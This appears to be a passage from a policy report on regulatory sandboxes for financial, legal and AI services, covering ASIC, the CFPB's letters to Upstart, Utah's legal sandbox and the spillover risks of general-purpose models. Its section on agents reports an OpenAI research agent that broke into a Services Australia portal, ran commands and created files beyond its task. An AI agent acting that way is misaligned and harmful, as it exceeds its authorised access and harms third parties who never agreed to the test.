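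El Dimachki, however, argues that the number of participants is a poor measure of a sandbox. One or two highly innovative firms may achieve more than many ordinary ones, and a low number may mean only that the industry has few new ideas. ASIC's acceptance rate is also similar to those of regulators elsewhere. Defenders can also argue that low numbers show the entry bar is working. The 22 refusals for poor risk management support this argument, since each kept a badly prepared firm away from customers. The 48 refusals for incomplete information are more ambiguous, because ASIC does not ordinarily ask applicants for missing details and may have rejected some sound ideas over a badly completed form.

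The 2016 exemption had almost no entry requirements, yet only four firms used it in the first year, so entry requirements cannot be the whole reason for low take-up. The 2020 version abolished the cap of 100 retail clients, but admissions stayed at three or four a year. The cap was evidently not the main obstacle either, although the government changed several things at once, including the entry tests, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate.

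The lack of a route out of the sandbox probably matters more than the caps. Time in the sandbox does not shorten a licence application, and ASIC advises firms to apply six to nine months before the exemption ends. A firm can instead become an authorised representative from the start, without the sandbox's caps or deadline. Participants were generally positive about testing on a small number of customers, and complained more about the lack of guidance and the abrupt end to testing.

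Licensed firms can test only services that their licence does not already cover, which in practice excludes the major banks. No licensed firm has applied. ANZ, one of those banks, told the review that licensed firms already run controlled experiments elsewhere, usually under exemptions that regulators design for each firm.

### Replacing the fixed limits

El Dimachki mainly objects that the caps are the same for everyone and hard to change. The government has not amended the scheme since 2020, despite large changes in financial technology. ASIC has broad powers to grant other relief, but it was reluctant to use them in ways that might seem to contradict Parliament's intention. Putting the caps in legislation made it hard for the regulator to weaken or improve them.

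The review recommends that Australia repeal the legislation and let ASIC set limits to suit each business, with case managers and compulsory reporting. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), published in September, accepts this, but the repeal has not yet been scheduled in the legislative programme. The new model would resemble the British one and need more staff. In early 2026 the ASIC team that runs the sandbox and advises innovative firms had four people.

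Some firms also told the review that they want an AI sandbox to test uses such as financial advice and insurance claims handling. Claims handling is not eligible under the present scheme, and the A$5 million cap would be a poor safeguard for it because a system that assesses claims need not take money from customers. It could wrongly refuse thousands of customers' claims without using up any of the cap.

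## The federal no-action letter for Upstart's AI lending model

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US federal regulator of consumer finance, issued its first no-action letter in September 2017. The letter went to Upstart, a California company whose machine-learning model decides who qualifies for personal loans and what interest they pay. Unlike Arizona and Australia, the CFPB published no cap on customers or money, but it limited the relief to one anti-discrimination law and one described model. The arrangement ended in 2022, when Upstart wanted to change the model faster than the CFPB could review it.

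### What the letter covered

Lenders on Upstart's platform use the same model to assess loan applicants. The model uses information about education and employment as well as ordinary credit data. Upstart's legal concern was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. The ban covers "disparate impact", where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group and either serves no legitimate business need or serves one that a less discriminatory rule could meet equally well. No regulator had specified which tests would show that an AI model met this standard.

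In the letter, D'Angelo (2017), a CFPB associate director, assured Upstart that staff had no present intention to recommend action against it under ECOA. The letter lasted three years and covered the model for fixed-term unsecured loans, as Upstart had described it in its application and in a confidential compliance plan. It did not cover other uses of the model, other products, other laws or other companies, including the lenders on Upstart's platform. The letter did not bind even the CFPB, whose staff could revoke it at any time. One stated ground for revoking it was a change to any material feature of the product.

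In return, Upstart tested its model for discrimination and sent the CFPB information every quarter. It also had to give notice before it considered new variables (Brody, Lev and colleagues, 2017, *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Alternative Credit Lending Platform*).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFPB's First No-Action Letter* (2017) describes the CFPB's policy at the time, which asked applicants how far their request was limited in time and in volume of transactions. The published letter has only the time limit. When Upstart applied, its platform had produced about 80,000 loans worth just over $1 billion. In 2021 alone, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB. By then the letter covered a large business with few features of a small test.

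### The results the CFPB published in 2019

After 22 months, the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* gave the first results. Upstart had run its applicants through its own model and a hypothetical "traditional" model that used only standard application and credit-file data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower in relative terms. For every race, ethnicity and sex that Upstart tested, approvals were 23% to 29% higher and interest rates were 15% to 17% lower. Applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to get a loan, and those with credit scores of 620 to 660 were about twice as likely.

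Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the CFPB did not replicate them. Upstart also built the traditional model used for comparison, and a weak one would make the gains look larger. The results combine the effects of the new data and the machine learning, so they cannot show whether the education data helped.

The fair-lending test compared the same two models to see whether Upstart's produced larger gaps between groups than the traditional one and, if so, whether people from different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate. The results for minority, female and older applicants showed no gap that needed further analysis under the compliance plan.

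A model can pass that test and still leave a large gap. Suppose that a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants (these numbers are invented). If a new model approves 27% more of each group, the rates become 63.5% and 50.8%. Many more Black applicants get loans, but their approval rate is still 0.8 times that of white applicants:

40 / 50 = 50.8 / 63.5 = 0.8.

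The new model has not widened the gap, so it passes. A test that compared the groups directly would flag both models.

### Education data and the second letter

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*. Its researchers requested quotes on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to a 24-year-old graduate in New York, changing only the university. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) recounts that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more.

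Upstart replied that the group had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, during which both the model and the borrower's credit report had changed. It attributed only about half of the price differences to those changes. The group answered that any relevant change in credit score fell outside the period of its report. The dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to test a model that the company keeps changing.

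Democratic senators then questioned Upstart, which explained that it did not use the individual university. It sorted about 2,700 institutions into eight groups, mainly by their students' average admission-test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. After talks with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, Upstart dropped test scores and began grouping institutions by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures so that, taken together, institutions where one racial minority group predominates rank equally with the rest.

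On 30 November 2020 the CFPB gave Upstart a second no-action letter, with a term of 36 months. It was broader than the first because it also covered the CFPB's power to act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Under the conditions listed in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues New No-Action Letter to Upstart* (2020), Upstart had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to the model, supply technical documentation and the software code for its tests, and research less discriminatory versions.

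The next day Upstart and the two organisations appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor of the lending model. The no-action letter did not prevent this kind of outside pressure.

### What the monitor found

As in the example above, the monitor divided each group's approval rate by the rate for its comparison group, which for Black applicants was non-Hispanic white applicants. It investigated any ratio below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022, and no other group it tested had a ratio that low. The exact ratios are confidential. Relman Colfax stressed that such a gap is common in credit models and does not prove a violation. It also found no evidence that any single variable acted as a stand-in for race, sex or age, although its method could not check the combinations of variables that the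 model creates internally. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The monitor looked for alternatives because a less discriminatory model that served the same purpose could make the existing one unlawful. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) describes two alternatives in detail, Model 2 and Model 4. The figures for loans and profits assume that Upstart's existing model predicts risk perfectly, which it does not.

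| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lenders' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor considered Model 2 a viable replacement and Model 4 too inaccurate to recommend. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so Model 2 was an alternative to a model no longer in use. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same search to every future version.

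Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. A model's error varies from one sample of borrowers to another, and the monitor put that variation at about 10 points for Upstart's model. It proposed that Upstart adopt any fairer model whose average error fell within that range. Upstart instead compares two models on the same samples, which cancels out much of the chance variation and reveals small but consistent losses of accuracy. Upstart treats those losses as a reason to reject a model. It argued that it has less room for error than a bank because outside lenders and investors fund the loans and would leave if the predictions got worse.

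The monitor replied that a measurable loss of accuracy may not matter in practice. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the period used to train it, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from the following quarter. This evidence is only moderately strong, because the experiment used a simplified model and some later data had influenced its design. The monitor's structural argument seems stronger. Developers tune a model for accuracy, so almost any fairer version will score slightly worse, and a rule that requires equal accuracy will rarely allow one.

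Relman Colfax, the monitor, acknowledged in its final report (2024) that a court might side with Upstart. The company had adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, but under the original agreement it was supposed to adopt every one.

### Why the letter ended

On 13 April 2022, Upstart notified the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB asked for more time to examine them. On 27 May, Upstart asked the CFPB to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, so that it would end on 30 May. The CFPB treated this as a request to terminate the letter and terminated it on 8 June.

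The termination order gives the speed of model changes as the reason. Banking Dive quotes the CFPB as writing that Upstart wanted to make "time-sensitive model changes" that were not possible under the appropriate level of review. RegReport's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022) adds that Upstart expected to make more urgent revisions because credit markets were volatile.

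Upstart's statement gave the same reason but also mentioned "changing priorities at the Bureau". Three days before Upstart's request, the CFPB had replaced the office that ran the no-action programme and called the programme ineffective. The letter was probably less useful to Upstart once the agency had lost interest in no-action letters. Still, both sides cited the need for quick changes, and their dispute over review time began before the reorganisation.

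The CFPB had its own reason to review the changes slowly, because it worried that the public would read the letter as a finding that the model complied with ECOA. This resembles the "stamp of approval" problem in financial sandboxes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues Order Terminating Upstart No-Action Letter* (2022), the CFPB thought it could responsibly keep the letter in place only with more rigorous monitoring, which would take more time and staff. It also stated that it had not done the analysis needed to decide whether the model violated ECOA. By then, nearly five years had passed since the first letter, and Upstart had sent the CFPB regular reports throughout.

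### Relief for a model that keeps changing

Upstart's business depended on updating its model. In its application for the second letter, Upstart (2020) reported nine major versions and many minor ones in six years, and said that its model approved 44% more applicants than the traditional model in 2019, up from 27% in 2018. Updates may not account for all of that increase, since the mix of applicants could also have changed, but the company had good reason to think that they helped borrowers as well as itself.

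Nine major versions in six years averages one every eight months, so a 36-month letter would span four or five of them. A regulator could forbid changes during a short test, but over three years a frozen credit model's predictions would get worse as the economy changed. Some borrowers would pay too much, and others would get loans they could not repay.

Reviewing every version also delays improvements. Suppose each review takes two months (an invented figure). With a major version every eight months, borrowers would get each improvement two months late. If the company also wanted to make significant changes every month, it would submit a new one before the regulator had finished reviewing the last.

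The regulator could instead approve a set of tests and let the company release any version that passes. The monitor recommended something similar when an update to Upstart's model made the monitor's analysis outdated. The CFPB's 2020 conditions also included tests, but kept the requirement that Upstart notify the agency before making significant changes. A testing rule needs a pass mark, however, and Upstart and its monitor could not agree on one even for a model that only assesses loans. A general-purpose model also changes from version to version, and has no single task on which to set a pass mark.

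### The CFPB's policies since 2022

The CFPB let its no-action and sandbox policies expire on 30 September 2022. It said the policies had not advanced their aim of helping innovation that benefits consumers and fell short on transparency and public participation, according to ICBA's *CFPB Ending No-Action Letter, Sandbox Policies* (2022).

The CFPB then revived both policies in January 2025, days before a change of administration. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) explains that the new versions aimed to fix problems such as dominance by single firms and the movement of staff between government and private practice.

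Both policies lasted four months. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, and Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) lists the two policies among them. The CFPB described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" but told its staff not to rely on the documents during a review, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). So as of May 2025, the CFPB had no policy in force under which another AI lender could apply for a letter like Upstart's.

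## Utah's legal services sandbox and its complaint records

In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the practice of law in the state, opened a sandbox for legal services. The court's ordinary rules bar non-lawyers from owning law firms or sharing lawyers' fees, and bar unlicensed people and software from practising law. According to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), firms in the sandbox receive what amount to waivers of both restrictions. The sandbox is separate from Utah's later AI programme.

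The justices acted because most people with legal problems get little or no help. They cited an estimate that 82% of the legal needs of lower-income Utahns went unmet. In the founding order (reproduced in Utah Supreme Court, 2025), they told the regulator to compare a new service with what clients could otherwise get, which is often no lawyer at all. They also accepted that the regulator would not respond to some harms, and left the affected clients to seek redress through ordinary lawsuits.

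None of the risk tiers in Utah's sandbox has a scale cap. Australia's A$5 million cap limits direct losses even if nobody notices them. Utah relies mainly on detecting harm and then acting, so clients there depend much more on the quality of the regulator's information.

### How the risk tiers work

A service's tier depends on how closely a Utah-licensed lawyer is involved. The court assumes licensed lawyers are competent and considers a service riskier when they are less involved. The Innovation Office, which runs the scheme, began with four tiers and later merged them into three. It also renamed them "innovation levels" because "risk" sounded negative, according to *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (2025) by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver.

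| Tier | Who provides the legal help | Check before launch | Data reports | Audit of case files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Licensed lawyers, in a business that non-lawyers may own or share profits in | No competence test | Every three months | Not required |
| Moderate | A trained non-lawyer or software, with a lawyer overseeing development and regular quality reviews | No competence test | Monthly | At the regulator's discretion |
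| High | A non-lawyer or software, with little or no continuing involvement by a lawyer | Two independent lawyers assess the service | Monthly | After 20 to 30 closed cases |

Applicants themselves describe their service and assess its risk to clients. The Innovation Office checks the application, a volunteer committee makes a recommendation, and the justices decide. As of June 2024, the justices had never refused a firm the committee recommended. A firm with several services may need authorisation in several tiers, and must apply again to add an area of law.

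The tier does not depend on how much a client could lose. An investor-owned firm whose lawyers handle severe injury claims is in the low tier, while software that prepares name-change petitions without a lawyer is in the high tier.

High-tier firms must also name the specific service they will offer, such as responding to an eviction notice. The court acknowledged in 2023 that these limits need some flexibility. Rasa, which helps people clear criminal records, also needed permission to handle a related kind of court motion. Timpanogos, which helps survivors of domestic violence get protective orders, needed permission to help with stalking injunctions too.

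After 12 months of satisfactory progress, a firm can apply for an annual licence and report only every six months. It must first have closed 50 cases in the low tier, 100 in the moderate tier or 150 in the high tier, and passed a compliance review.

The office supervises a firm more closely when it suspects harm or the firm breaks the rules. It can move the firm to "watch" and then "warning", neither of which restricts its services, and can then suspend or terminate it. Missing a reporting deadline by 15 days is enough to get a firm suspended. This is strict, but the office relies on the reported data to regulate firms.

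### Where software fitted in

At launch, software that only completed legal documents, with a lawyer involved, belonged in the low tier. The office later removed document completion from the sandbox's list of services. Software that practised law in other ways went into the moderate tier if a lawyer oversaw it and the high tier if not.

Rocket Lawyer, an online platform where people create legal documents and find independent lawyers, was an early entrant, according to Lawyers Mutual's *Rocket Lawyer Expands Reach in Utah*. An early summary, IAALS's *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm*, counted about 3,000 services, more than 550 of them delivered by software with a lawyer involved.

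The high tier would have been the most informative about AI that advises clients on its own, but it produced no evidence. The court had authorised only one high-tier firm by January 2024, and that firm withdrew without ever launching its services (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel 2025, the outcomes volume of the IAALS evaluation).

The moderate-tier figures do not separate out software either. By January 2024 moderate-tier firms had provided 43,900 of the sandbox's 76,216 services (58%). However, about 79% of all services fell into the office's category for lawyers and their staff, which also includes document software used with a lawyer's involvement. The other category combines human non-lawyers with software. Nobody can therefore calculate a complaint rate for software from these figures, let alone for AI.

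New firms also seem to have used less technology than reformers hoped. *5 Years Into Legal Regulatory Reforms in Arizona and Utah* (Legal Tech News, 2025) reports that Stanford researchers think the reforms have helped groups such as immigrants and veterans, but that entrants could invest more in new technology.

### What the complaint records show

The office regulates three kinds of harm: a client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fails to exercise legal rights through ignorance or bad advice, or buys an unnecessary or inappropriate service. IAALS's 2019 model, on which Utah largely based its sandbox, also counted overpaying and never seeking legal help as harms. Utah left both out, although the sandbox was meant to solve the problem of people not seeking legal help.

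Complaints were rare. The table shows running totals, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Date | Services | All complaints | Harm-related complaints | Services per harm-related complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2021 | About 3,000 | About 3 | 2 | About 1,500 |
| March 2023 | Over 40,000 | 14 | 7 | Over 5,700 |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 14 or 19 | 9 | 8,468 |

The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Innovation Office Monthly Report* (2021) records two complaints in December 2021, neither related to harm. The office's *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) gives a rate of less than one complaint per 4,800 services up to September 2022. That rate apparently covers only harm-related complaints, which included two about bad legal results and three about unexercised rights.

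The January 2024 complaint total is uncertain because the published figures conflict. Cornett and colleagues give 14 complaints but also a rate of one per 4,011 services, which implies 19. The higher number is more plausible, since the court had already counted 14 complaints ten months earlier and harm-related complaints had risen since. The evaluation also gives the complaint rate as less than 0.01% of services. The correct rate is about 0.012% for harm-related complaints and, if there were 19 complaints in total, 0.025% for all complaints. Even with these corrections, complaints appear to have been very rare.

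The complaint rate is higher per client, because many people received more than one service. In March 2023 the court counted 24,000 clients, which works out to one harm-related complaint for every 3,400. The office investigated all seven complaints and concluded that the firms had resolved each to everyone's satisfaction.

### What complaints miss

Clients often cannot tell when legal advice is bad. Someone whose adviser overlooks a valid defence to an eviction may conclude that the case was hopeless. This problem applies most directly to the second regulated harm, failing to exercise legal rights, because a client who knew about a right would probably have used it.

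Some mistakes also take years to appear. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the sandbox's largest category in 15 of the first 18 months with data, and a mistake in a will may not be found until after the client has died.

Suppose that only one harmed client in 100 complains (an invented figure). The nine harm-related complaints would then represent

9 × 100 = 900 harmful services,

or about 1.2% of the total. If one in ten complained, the share would be 0.12%. The records cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody measured how often harmed clients complain.

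Clients also have limited incentive to file complaints, and those who want money back have little to gain from doing so. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* warns that the office does not help resolve individual complaints and may share the information with the firm.

The falling complaint rate is also weak evidence that firms improved. Only two of the nine harm-related complaints came after March 2023, while the number of services nearly doubled. Firms may have improved, but the mix of work also changed. Business, military and immigration services had become the largest categories by late 2022, and clients may be less likely to complain about some kinds of work. Recent clients had also had less time to discover problems.

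The regulator had two better sources of information than complaints. Firms had to report what each client asked for, received and paid, and what the outcome was, so analysts could look for mismatches and poor results. The office also arranged for lawyers with relevant expertise to audit case files, which can reveal errors that clients never noticed.

But the office completed only three audits during the period that Cornett and colleagues studied. All three were of moderate-tier firms, and the auditors found no evidence of material harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. Under the standard procedure an audit covers 20 files, which the firm itself gathers and redacts. Three audits would cover about 60 files. Even if those files were a random sample, and 5% of all cases contained a harmful error, there would be nearly a 5% chance of finding none:

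(1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

The audits are decent evidence against very frequent errors at those three firms, but they provide little evidence about errors that affect one client in 100.

Utah's principle of comparing services with existing alternatives was also hard to apply, because nobody systematically collects equivalent data on traditional law firms. The sandbox may well have been safer than ordinary legal practice, and for many clients it was very likely better than no help, but its complaint rate does not establish either.

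In March 2023, in response to criticism that relying on complaints was too passive, the court required firms to ask every client how likely they were to recommend the service and how they had benefited. These questions reach clients who would never file a complaint, but they measure satisfaction, and a client can be satisfied with wrong advice.

### Who evaluated the scheme

The main outside evaluations come from Stanford and IAALS, and both are favourable. In 2022 Stanford researchers studied Utah's sandbox alongside reforms in Arizona, which had abolished its limits on law firm ownership. They concluded that the changes could "spur significant innovation", according to LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022). LawNext also reported that the reforms had not harmed consumers, but Utah's complaint data cannot support a claim that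 strong. Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca updated the study in 2025 with *Legal Innovation After Reform*.

Neither group of evaluators is fully independent of the sandbox. Lucy Ricca, who co-wrote both Stanford reports, used to run the Utah office and was still on the court's sandbox committee in March 2023. Ricca also co-wrote the IAALS model behind the scheme, and IAALS made in-kind contributions to the office when it started. The evaluators know the sandbox unusually well, but they have a stake in its success. They still disclose many weaknesses in their reports, and Cornett and colleagues call the data on service quality "extremely limited".

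Many of the critics also have a financial interest, since lawyers may lose business to the new firms. Eisenberg raised concerns in *The Sandbox* (Utah Bar Journal, 2022) after chairing a lawyers' association committee that looked into changes that would benefit consumers. The state bar also pressed the court to admit only firms that meaningfully improved access to justice in Utah.

### How the court narrowed the sandbox

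The pilot was originally due to last two years. In 2021 the court extended it to seven, to give the reforms more time to take effect and researchers more time to assess them. The Utah Supreme Court (2022) kept that term in its amended order, so the pilot expires in August 2027. The time limit applies to the whole scheme, so an early entrant could serve clients for nearly seven years.

In March 2023 the court stopped taking applications while it changed the entry rules. New applicants would have to show that the sandbox would let them reach people underserved by the legal market. Outside investment that only paid for advertising existing services would not qualify. The court also added background checks and required owners and managers who were not lawyers to accept duties of loyalty, confidentiality, diligence and candour towards clients.

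The court wanted to focus limited staff on firms that might help underserved people. The office cost about $384,000 a year to run, and the court expected only about $25,000 in fees from firms in the first year. Its members also had to supervise many firms whose services looked like ordinary legal work. Of the 51 authorised firms in January 2024, 37 were in the low tier.

The second round of changes, in September 2024, affected firms already in the sandbox. The underserved clients now had to be in Utah, and the court told the office to list every existing firm that did not meet the new test. For each, the office had to recommend termination, with or without an accommodation, or a move to provisional status, under which a firm cannot provide legal services. The court also excluded for-profit firms from immigration work, although immigration had been the sandbox's second-largest category in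 January 2024. The court said it tightened the entry test because low-tier firms had used a disproportionate share of the office's resources and because the number and variety of firms made their data hard to analyse.

In the same letter, the court reopened applications, resumed audits of moderate-tier and high-tier firms, and retired the badge that firms had displayed to show they were authorised. Some of the scheme's leaders had worried that firms were using authorisation as an endorsement from the court, much like the "stamp of approval" problem in finance.

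The founding order had provided for firms with safe services to obtain a licence for the general market. As of February 2025, after the scheme had been narrowed, firms still had no way to obtain one, and their annual licences lasted only until the end of the pilot. Firms told the evaluators that this uncertainty discouraged them from joining or staying.

The office also reduced what it publishes. In early 2025 it removed its archive of monthly reports, which ran from October 2020 to January 2024, and replaced it with a short table of figures. It later resumed monthly updates, but with fewer figures and no archive. When a firm leaves, the office replaces its authorisation documents with termination papers, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what the firm had permission to do.

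## How a general-purpose model changes who a test can harm

In the schemes described so far, the people most at risk were usually the firm's own customers or applicants, and the regulator understood the activity it was supervising. But a product that contains a general-purpose model can harm people who have never heard of the firm, or move into fields its regulator knows nothing about. Each of the five channels of spillover below defeats a different set of scope limits.

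### One product, many laws

Suppose a letting agency joins a housing regulator's sandbox to test an assistant for its tenants, which it built on a general-purpose model to answer questions about rent and repairs. A tenant with damp walls asks when the landlord must fix them, then whether she can withhold rent. She then asks whether the damp explains her son's cough, and how much of his sister's inhaler he can take. The housing regulator can judge the first answer, but the later ones fall under rules on legal advice and medicine, over which it may have no authority, and its staff might not recognise a bad answer.

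The consequences depend on how the regulator wrote the relief. If it waived one named housing rule, all other laws still apply, and the tenant may have a claim over the medical advice. If it granted relief for the product as a whole, it may have set aside protections that nobody had thought about.

Ordinary law can deal with some of the mistakes AI assistants make. Allen describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about the airline's bereavement policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. That mistake became plain once the airline applied its real policy, but a parent who gives a child the wrong dose on an assistant's advice may never connect the result with the assistant.

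Several regulators could supervise such a test together, but joint testing has a poor record even within finance. The Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group of financial regulators, opened a cross-border sandbox to applications in 2020. Firms had to meet the criteria of every country where they wanted to test. Nine of 38 applications passed and two reached live testing, according to Allen, and by 2025 there had been no second cohort. Regulators of housing, law and medicine have less in common than financial regulators do, so they would probably find it harder to agree on a test.

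### Agents and people who never joined the test

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with little human help, for example by searching websites and running code. It can therefore affect anyone whose computer it can reach.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out this sequence using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

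OpenAI told the agency that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the data as aggregate health statistics and file names.

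The direct harm was small, but it took a long time for anyone to notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff saw the email the next day, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

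This case shows that some scope limits would have helped little, but it is not evidence that sandboxes fail, because no regulator was supervising the run and a sandbox would presumably have required more safeguards. The run had no customers, so a cap on customer numbers would have implied a maximum direct loss of zero. The power to stop a test would have been useless for the 54 days before the breach appears in OpenAI's records, and the agent had done its damage in about an hour. A promise to compensate customers would not have covered Services Australia, which had no contract with the firm for this work and did not know about the test.

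Only limits on the agent itself, such as restricting it to approved websites or running it in a closed copy of the internet, would have prevented the breach. Both make the test less realistic, much as the FCA's "virtual sandbox" would have done.

The Australian government has responded by planning to impose duties on developers. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and intends to create an AI safety regulator. One recommendation suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for the developer of a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Such an offence would protect people whether or not they were customers. It is less clear what protected them in June. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because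 it had not technically broken the law, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly.

### One model under many firms

Australia's A$5 million cap covers related companies together, but unrelated firms that buy the same model would each get a full cap. If all 19 firms that ASIC accepted had built their products on one model, a single flaw in it could have put A$95 million (19 × A$5 million) at risk.

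Sharing a model also makes the losses arrive together. Imagine 20 sandbox firms, each of which can lose at most £500,000 of its customers' money. Each firm's model has a 5% chance of a serious fault that loses all of it. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss is the same whether the firms use 20 separate models or share one:

20 × 5% × £500,000 = £500,000.

With separate models that fail independently, the chance that five or more firms fail is under 0.3%. With one shared model, there is a 5% chance that all 20 fail and their customers lose £10 million. A regulator that judged each firm separately would see the same modest risk in both cases.

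Regulators could instead cap the total exposure to each model across all the tests that use it. They would need to know which model and version each firm had bought.

One advantage of a shared model is that a fault found in one test is a warning to everyone else who uses the model. But regulators have to pass the warning on, and Allen argues that they may be reluctant to do so. A regulator that has chosen a firm and wants it to succeed has a reason to keep bad news quiet. Allen adds in the draft of *Sandbox Boundaries* that a country may withhold information about new technology because foreign regulators could pass it to competing firms.

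### A model that changes during the test

Many firms rent their model from a supplier, which can replace it with a new version during a test. For example, a pension company might test an assistant that explains annual statements and find that for four months it declines to recommend anything. If the supplier then releases a version tuned to be more helpful, the assistant might start telling people to move their savings, even though the company's instructions, interface and customers have not changed.

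Upstart's no-action letter ended over the pace of its model updates, but Upstart made those updates itself and gave notice of them. A firm that uses another company's model may first learn of a change from its customers.

The firm can use one fixed version of the model until the test ends, which makes the results easier to interpret. But if the supplier has withdrawn that version by then, the firm will launch its product with a model it never tested.

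### Copies that outlive the test

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them.

Suppose a start-up tests a homework tutor on 2,000 pupils and publishes the tutor's weights so that schools can run it on their own machines. Three months later the regulator finds that the tutor gives children dangerous advice about dieting, and closes the test. The start-up can switch off its own service but not the copies. A loan made in a sandbox test also outlasts the test, but the borrower eventually repays it or defaults, whereas a copied model can keep reaching new people indefinitely.

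Customer caps, time limits and exit plans don't apply to people who have downloaded the weights. A ban on publishing weights during the test would be an effective limit. If the start-up had adapted a model whose weights were already public, the ban would cover only its own changes, and the original model would still be available to everyone.

### What a clean test proves

Firms and regulators naturally take comfort from a test in which nobody was harmed, but how much they should depends on the size of the test.

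Suppose that a test covers n uses of a product, each with the same independent chance p of causing serious harm. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

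p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean test would have been less than one in 20. The table applies the rule to three sizes of test. The last column assumes that the product then goes on general sale and people use it 100 million times a year, for example 10 million people using it ten times each.

| Uses in the test, none harmful | Upper bound on the harm rate | Serious harms a year at that rate |
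|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | 1,200,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003%, or 1 in 333,333 | 300 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But 250 uses without a serious harm are weak evidence about a product that millions of people will use. A firm would need 30 million such uses to lower the bound to ten serious harms in 100 million uses, and a trial of that size would be closer to a national launch than a test.

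The rule applies to any product, but with a payment app the regulator can usually say what a harm would cost. If losses are capped at £500 per person, harm to 30,000 people costs at most £15 million, and the firm could set money aside to repay them. Nobody can put a similar limit on the harm from wrong answers about medicine.

Because a scale cap keeps n small, a successful test leaves open the possibility of a great many harms after launch. Expanding in stages helps with this. After n clean uses, a stage of 10n further uses would produce at most about

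10n × 3/n = 30

serious harms on average at the upper bound, whatever the value of n. If the regulator pauses the expansion as soon as harms appear, the total should stay well below what a sudden national launch might cause.

Some harms are too rare for testing to reveal. If one in every 100 million agent runs ended in something like the Medicare breach (an invented figure), a test of one million runs would have only about a 1% chance of including such a run.

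### When the bound fails

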